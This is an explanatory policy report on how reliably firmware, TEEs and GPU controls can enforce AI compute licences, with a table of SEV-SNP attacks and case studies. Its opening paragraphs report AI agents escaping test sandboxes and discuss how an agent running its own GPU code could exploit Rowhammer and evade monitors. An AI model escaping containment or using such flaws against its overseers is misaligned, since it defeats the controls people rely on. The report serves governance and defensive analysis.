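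How much an AI model could do depends on whether it can choose what the GPU runs. A model that only produces text through fixed software cannot choose, although someone could hide a malicious program in the files of a downloaded model. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code may be able to. The Next Web notes that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, broke out of its sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, and that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July; neither escape needed a hardware flaw.

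A cautious operator would run an agent's code on a machine without a GPU and let separate, fixed software handle the model's own calculations. This is impractical if the agent's job is to develop GPU programs or train other models. In that case, restricting the GPU to approved programs, with a check like Honeycomb's, would help only if the check also examined how each program uses memory, because Rowhammer consists of reads that the program is entitled to make. The same limitation would apply to a hypervisor like Guillotine's, which approves each request to the GPU.

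The enforcing code could also watch the GPU's count of corrected errors and stop the workload if the count jumps. GPUThor suggests such monitoring but reports that the counter largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors. An attacker could read the same counter to learn when a bit had flipped. GPUThor detected flips more quickly by timing GPU programs, which take longer to finish if the GPU corrects an error during the run.

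NVIDIA could make some repairs in software. The driver could keep page tables far enough from ordinary data that a program could not hammer the rows beside them. It could also check every value from the GPU before using it, which would block the route from the GPU to the kernel even if the memory stayed vulnerable. Preventing the bit flips requires memory that counts how often a program activates each row and refreshes neighbouring rows in time, and owners cannot add that to GPUs they already have.

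## How reliable firmware enforcement has proved

Researchers have broken almost every link between the enforcing code and the accelerator at least once, but these laboratory breaks don't show how often enforcement would fail in practice. No field records exist for firmware that restricts the hardware's owner, because no government or company has yet run AI servers under expiring permissions and counted the operators who bypassed them.

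There also appears to be no published test in which a TEE held an accelerator to a power limit or an isolation policy against a determined opponent. Ansari classes hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

There is equally little evidence of real attacks on SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek judged that StackWarp was unlikely to be used outside a laboratory, and suggested that the most likely attackers would be a cloud provider's rogue employee or a sophisticated intruder. The owner of a restricted AI server might gain a great deal from an attack, whereas a cloud provider has little to gain from robbing its own customers. Because a forged attestation report also looks like a genuine one, an issuer of permissions can infer very little from the lack of known cases.

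### Breaks and repairs since 2023

The table lists the main public attacks on SEV-SNP. The interval runs from the researchers' report to AMD's first fix for its server processors, and a dash marks an unknown one.

| Made public | Attack | Access needed | Report to first fix | Does a fix exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | CacheWarp: the host discarded a guest's writes | Hypervisor | — | Yes, microcode for Zen 3 |
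| 2024 | Heckler and WeSee: the guest trusted false interrupts | Hypervisor | — | Yes, in the guest's Linux kernel |
| December 2024 | BadRAM: one piece of memory had two addresses | An altered or non-compliant memory module | — | Yes, a start-up check |
| February 2025 | EntrySign: the processor accepted unofficial microcode | Host administrator | About 3 months | Yes |
| September 2025 | Battering RAM: a device redirected memory after start-up | Opened case and control of the host | No fix planned | No |
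| October 2025 | RMPocalypse: the host corrupted the RMP during set-up | Hypervisor | — | Yes |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail: a probe read patterns in encrypted memory | Opened case and control of the host | No fix planned | No |
| January 2026 | StackWarp: the host shifted a guest's stack pointer | Hypervisor | — | Yes, from July 2025 |
| April 2026 | Fabricked: set-up writes disappeared | Hypervisor and boot firmware | 3 to 4 months | Yes, from November 2025 |
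| May 2026 | BreakFAST: the Secure Processor misused its authority | Hypervisor | 2 to 3 months | Yes, from December 2025 |
| June 2026 | Staleus: the Secure Processor read outdated memory | Hypervisor | — | Yes, from November 2025 |
| 2026 | MilanLaunchy and BadFuse: old firmware gave up the root seed | Host administrator who can rewrite the firmware chip | No action planned on BadFuse | No, for Milan |
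| September 2026 | DDRop: memory writes vanished | Opened case and control of the host | — | No, on current chips |
| November 2026 | Mior: a graphics card stood in for memory | Hypervisor and boot firmware | — | Partly; platform firmware due in December |
| November 2026 | SKYFALL: saved guest data leaked from a cache | Hypervisor | — | Yes, microcode from August 2026 |

Where both dates are known, AMD produced its first fix within about four months, which is respectable for processor firmware. Three of the four attacks without a fix require someone to open the machine's case.

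These intervals measure how fast AMD responds once someone reports a flaw to it, but a server is exposed from the day it leaves the factory. RMPocalypse affects EPYC Milan, which AMD launched in March 2021, so vulnerable processors had been on sale for more than four and a half years before the flaw became public. AMD launched the EPYC 9005 series in October 2024 and released its first firmware against Mior in August 2026. If the Mior flaw was there from the start, as seems likely, no issuer could have relied on a 9005's attestation report during those 22 months against an operator who knew about the flaw.

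Operators also need time to install a fix. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Microsoft was still fixing the AMD-based machines in Azure's confidential computing service when RMPocalypse became public. More than a year later, Debian's *CVE-2025-0033* still listed Debian's stable releases as vulnerable, with a fixed package only in the development branches. A server's owner can get the fix from the motherboard's maker instead, but an issuer cannot assume that the owner has done so.

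Researchers usually wait for a fix before they publish a flaw. AMD had fixed the Fabricked flaw in its main server processors by 15 December 2025 and announced it four months later. During those months, an issuer had no public reason to reject the older firmware, but anyone who compared the old and new versions might have worked out what had changed. An issuer could avoid this problem by requiring every new firmware release after a fixed period, say 60 days, even if its fixes have not been disclosed.

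The table also undercounts the flaws. It omits two from AMD's February 2026 bulletin, one that let a malicious hypervisor bypass the RMP's protections and another that let it reconfigure the IOMMU. Nor does AMD regard every new attack as a new flaw. PowerHooK recovers bytes of an encryption key from small changes in the processor's power draw, which the host measures in software. AMD considers it another way to exploit known weaknesses and points out that it relies on the processor's energy-metering interface. A guest's owner can refuse to run on a host that leaves this interface on, so an issuer should require it to be off.

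### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest thing to a field trial of accelerator limits began on 25 February 2021, when NVIDIA released the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card. Cryptocurrency miners had been buying up cards NVIDIA meant for gamers, so the company limited the 3060 to about half its normal speed at mining Ethereum. The driver slowed the card when it detected signs of the mining algorithm. NVIDIA said the driver, the card's firmware and the chip performed a secure handshake, which was supposed to stop miners from removing the limit by replacing any one of them.

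The limit failed after about three weeks, without anyone breaking the handshake. In March, NVIDIA published a driver for developers that accidentally included internal code for lifting the limit on some set-ups. The card accepted the driver because it was genuine. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but miners had already copied it.

From May, NVIDIA sold a revised 3060 that needed a newer driver, and it extended the limit to other models. Requiring a newer driver is the same remedy as setting a minimum firmware version, and it had the usual weakness that cards already sold could still run the leaked driver. Mining programs then gradually weakened the limit on the later cards. In August 2021, a program called NBMiner restored them to about 70% of full mining speed. In May 2022, about 14 months after the first limited card went on sale, the mining company NiceHash released software that removed the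 limit entirely on most models. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which ended the effort to bypass the limit.

The leaked driver is the most relevant case for AI licensing. Secure boot would not have helped, because the faulty release came from NVIDIA, which holds the signing keys. A licensing scheme run through NVIDIA's firmware could fail in the same way if an engineer signed even one test version that skips the licence check.

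NiceHash's success is less directly relevant. The mining limit had to recognise one kind of work and allow the rest, so a program could escape it by no longer triggering it. A licence that stops all work can't be evaded this way, but a rule that allows ordinary computing and forbids large training runs would have the same weakness, because the firmware would again have to tell one kind of work from another.

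The limit still helped NVIDIA. For most of the period, miners who bought the later cards got less than full speed, which made the cards a poorer investment. NVIDIA could accept an imperfect limit because it was only trying to discourage mining, but such a limit would not be enough for an authority trying to prevent a single forbidden training run.

### A console that resisted for twelve years

Microsoft's Xbox One, released in November 2013, resisted attacks far longer. AMD built its main chip, which contains a secure processor that Microsoft designed. Microsoft assumed owners would attack everything outside that chip, including the memory and motherboard. Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer, said in a 2019 talk that the team wanted to defeat any physical attack that cost an owner less than about ten games, or $600.

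Nobody publicly broke the start-up of the Xbox One's secure processor for more than twelve years, although an exploit released in 2024 took over the part of the system that runs apps. In March 2026, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated a voltage-glitching attack on the original model. Microsoft cannot fix the consoles it has already sold, because their first boot program is permanently built into the chip.

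This is the best evidence that a company can keep hardware locked against its owner for a long time. An accelerator would need to stay locked for less than twelve years, because Petrie and Aarne estimate that older accelerators become useless for frontier work in under four.

However, the console was protecting something much cheaper. An attack costing $5,000 per machine would be too expensive for a player who wants free games, but cheap for the owner of a restricted eight-GPU server. Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in an official developer mode, so hobbyists had less reason to attack the console's security. An AI licensing scheme could not offer an equivalent, because running their own programs is what the owners of restricted accelerators would want.

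The Xbox One is also an example chosen because it succeeded. Nintendo's Switch, released in March 2017, used an NVIDIA Tegra chip with secure boot. Thirteen months later, researchers published a flaw in its permanent boot program that owners could exploit through the USB port. Nintendo could fix the flaw in later consoles but not in those already sold. The two consoles had similar aims and comparable opponents, yet the Xbox One's protection lasted more than eleven times as long, a difference that a buyer could not have predicted.

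### Reviews, published source code and a formal proof

To find flaws before attackers do, AMD cooperated with Google's security researchers on a review of the AMD Secure Processor, published in 2022. Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026), in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, credit the review with uncovering critical vulnerabilities. They also summarise Google's later review of Intel's TDX, which considered 81 possible avenues of attack, confirmed ten security flaws and led to five changes that strengthened the code.

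All the attacks in the table became public after Google reviewed AMD's firmware. The review probably eliminated some easier attacks, but the reviewers evidently missed many others, even though they were skilled and worked with AMD. The later attacks on the chip's internal network were probably hard to spot because they combine firmware gaps, such as a missing check that the routing rules were locked, with undocumented hardware behaviour.

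AMD published source code for the Secure Processor's firmware, which helped the ETH Zurich team find several of its attacks. The number of known breaks is therefore a poor way to compare AMD with manufacturers that disclose less. Readers also cannot be sure that the signed firmware on a particular chip was built from this code unless outsiders can use the code to build an identical copy of the firmware.

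Formal verification goes further than review because it covers every possible case within a mathematical model. Weerasena and colleagues, one of whom works at AMD, turned AMD's public specifications into a model of about 1,100 lines, wrote down 23 properties it should satisfy, and used a program called a solver to search for violations. To test page ownership, for example, they left the attacker's identity and the page's address open, and the solver found no combination in which someone other than the owner gained access.

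All 14 confidentiality properties and all seven integrity properties passed. The other two properties concerned availability. The first, that the hypervisor can always regain control of the processor, also passed. The second, that a guest which is ready to run will eventually make progress, failed. A stop order needs this second property, but Weerasena and colleagues add that no confidential virtual machine can have it if its hypervisor is untrusted.

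The 21 successes are narrower than they appear because the model covers AMD's rules but leaves out much of the machine. It assumes that a trusted cloud provider has set the platform up correctly. It excludes trusted I/O, the extension through which a guest would control a GPU most directly, and does not represent the processor's low-level behaviour. It also takes a correct RMP as given, so it does not cover RMPocalypse, Fabricked or Mior, which all corrupt the RMP while the Secure Processor is setting it up.

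The proof shows that each page's version number can only increase in the model, so nobody can restore old data there, but Staleus and DDRop both made guests read old data on real machines. The proof is still useful to AMD because it suggests that the rules are consistent and that engineers can concentrate on whether the hardware follows them. An issuer of permissions should not treat it as evidence that a particular server is secure.

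### Layers that fail together

If no single protection is reliable, designers can combine several. How much this helps depends on whether they fail for the same reasons.

Suppose an authority relies on two layers, and each fails in 10% of years. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in the same year with a probability of

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1%. Now suppose that both layers depend on one secure processor, and that it causes nine-tenths of each layer's failures. It fails in 9% of years and takes both layers with it, so the combined failure rate is just over 9%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one combined failure is about 10% in the first case and 61% in the second. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two cases would be large for almost any realistic choice.

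SEV-SNP's memory encryption, ownership checks and attestation all depend on the AMD Secure Processor, which sets up or operates each of them. An operator who turns on debugging for a guest bypasses several of these protections at once. The ETH Zurich team's *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces a family of successful attacks to untrusted software that can misconfigure the chip's interconnect. *Mior* (2026), the team's page on its latest attack, describes corrupting the interconnect routing "yet again".

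Adding NVIDIA's attestation gives only partly independent protection, because a verifier relies on the guest to report which GPU is attached. A licence check inside the GPU's firmware is more independent, since it depends on NVIDIA's keys and not on the host processor. A sealed power meter and a guarded breaker are more independent still, because even a perfect exploit against the Secure Processor would not help an attacker defeat the meter's seal.

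Even for separate layers, multiplying the probabilities that each fails is too optimistic, because an opponent who has defeated the first layer has every reason to spend more on the second, and can wait until both attacks are ready before using either. It makes more sense to estimate how much money and effort it would take to defeat the second layer. Repeating a software exploit on 1,000 servers takes almost no extra effort, whereas getting past 1,000 guarded breakers means sending people to them.

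### Stopping machines that ought to run

Enforcement can also fail by shutting down an accelerator whose owner has done nothing wrong. Reducing one kind of failure usually increases the other. For example, a system that treats every missing message as a violation will stop cheats, but it will also stop honest owners whose network connection is broken.

Short licences show the trade-off clearly. Suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators, and each renewal has a one-in-a-million chance of failing by accident. With hourly renewals, the expected number of wrongful stops in a year is

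10,000 × 8,760 × 0.000001 ≈ 88

or about one every four days. With monthly renewals it is 0.12, or one every eight years. The accelerators in a large training run wait for one another, so a single stop could interrupt the whole run. Starting each renewal early and retrying would prevent most of these accidents, though not one that affects the issuer itself.

In March 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working around the world because a certificate in their software had expired. The expired certificate also disabled the program that installed updates, so users had to download the repair by hand. An accelerator that needs a valid licence to start should therefore be able to accept a new licence, and new licensing firmware, while it is locked.

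A strict rule about firmware versions can also shut out honest owners. When AMD announced Fabricked on 14 April 2026, it had fixed the firmware for its main server processors but was still preparing the update for the embedded version of the 9005 series. An issuer that raised its minimum version for all of these chips that day would have refused owners who had no update to install.

Enforcement hardware also introduces faults. AMD's February bulletin lists a flaw that might let a guest make its host unavailable. On a shared server, one customer's workload could then stop another's without any order from the authority.

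A wrongful stop would do less harm if it slowed the accelerator instead of halting it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance. The owner could still run diagnostics and save work, but a training run that needed a month would take more than eight years. Running at 1% would help little if the owner depended on the GPU for an urgent service. It might also be enough to keep a small model running, so an authority that fears the model itself would probably want to halt the GPU completely.

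### How two surveys rate enforcement on the chip

Ansari rates mechanisms on a four-point scale from speculative to currently deployable. Those already in use are mostly administrative, such as export controls, data centre inspections and cloud providers' power to suspend accounts. Off-switches in the chip and hardware-enforced licences are two levels lower, as is the use of TEEs to prove to a regulator what an accelerator has been doing. Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view when sources disagreed, so they would not reflect an unpublished prototype at a chip company.

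The survey also sorts opponents by their resources. Commercial companies would mostly look for flaws in software and firmware, and Ansari thinks current techniques such as secure boot could in principle handle such attacks. Better-funded groups might add voltage glitching and side-channel attacks. States could edit individual chips in a laboratory, but Ansari considers this implausible for thousands of chips and worries more about a back door planted during manufacture.

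Recent attacks make the first category look too reassuring. An ordinary company could easily afford a DDRop device or the 2021 glitching equipment, so skill and willingness separate firms that attack software from groups that attack hardware more than money does. Ansari expects physical defences to need more room than some designers, such as Petrie, have allowed. Petrie's space for each security block looks tight to Ansari once engineers add protection against glitching and side channels.

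O'Gara and colleagues reached a similar view after a workshop with hardware-security researchers in August 2024, and listed protection against attackers with state resources as an open problem.

Koopmanschap and Barten rely less on the chip for enforcement. They compared eight detailed proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven of them, kill switches in four and firmware licences in three. In the scheme they favour, inspectors can have hardware powered off when other checks leave doubt and then keep verifying that it stays off. If doubt remains, the fallback is to shut down the whole facility.

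That fallback is convincing because an inspector can open the main breaker without knowing whether AMD's latest firmware has a flaw. Koopmanschap and Barten did not test this fallback either, but cutting the electricity is much better understood than attestation, and an inspector can check the result on a meter.

A complete shutdown works only on buildings that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as training needs fewer chips. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Chip-level licensing is meant for those chips, but their owners would have the most time and privacy to break it.

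### Discovery may get faster

Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published eight software attacks on SEV-SNP (counting MilanLaunchy and BadFuse as one), or roughly one every two months. These came from a small number of university teams with limited time, so an issuer who planned around that rate would probably underestimate the number of attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems now do original security research, but this does not show that they could break a secure processor.

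A model would speed up some parts of the work more than others. It can read AMD's published source code, compare two versions of a firmware file, or search an undocumented driver for missing checks far faster than a person. It cannot make a server restart faster after a crash, although an owner with 100 spare servers could run 100 experiments at once.

Manufacturers can use the same models to find flaws first, and AMD has the advantage of knowing its undocumented registers. But finding a flaw sooner helps only if the repair reaches the chip. Firmware updates still pass through server makers and operators, which has taken months, and no update can change a permanent boot program or add freshness checks to memory encryption. Faster discovery would therefore do the most lasting harm to chips already in use, because their unrepairable flaws would remain useful to attackers for as long as the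 chips are worth attacking.
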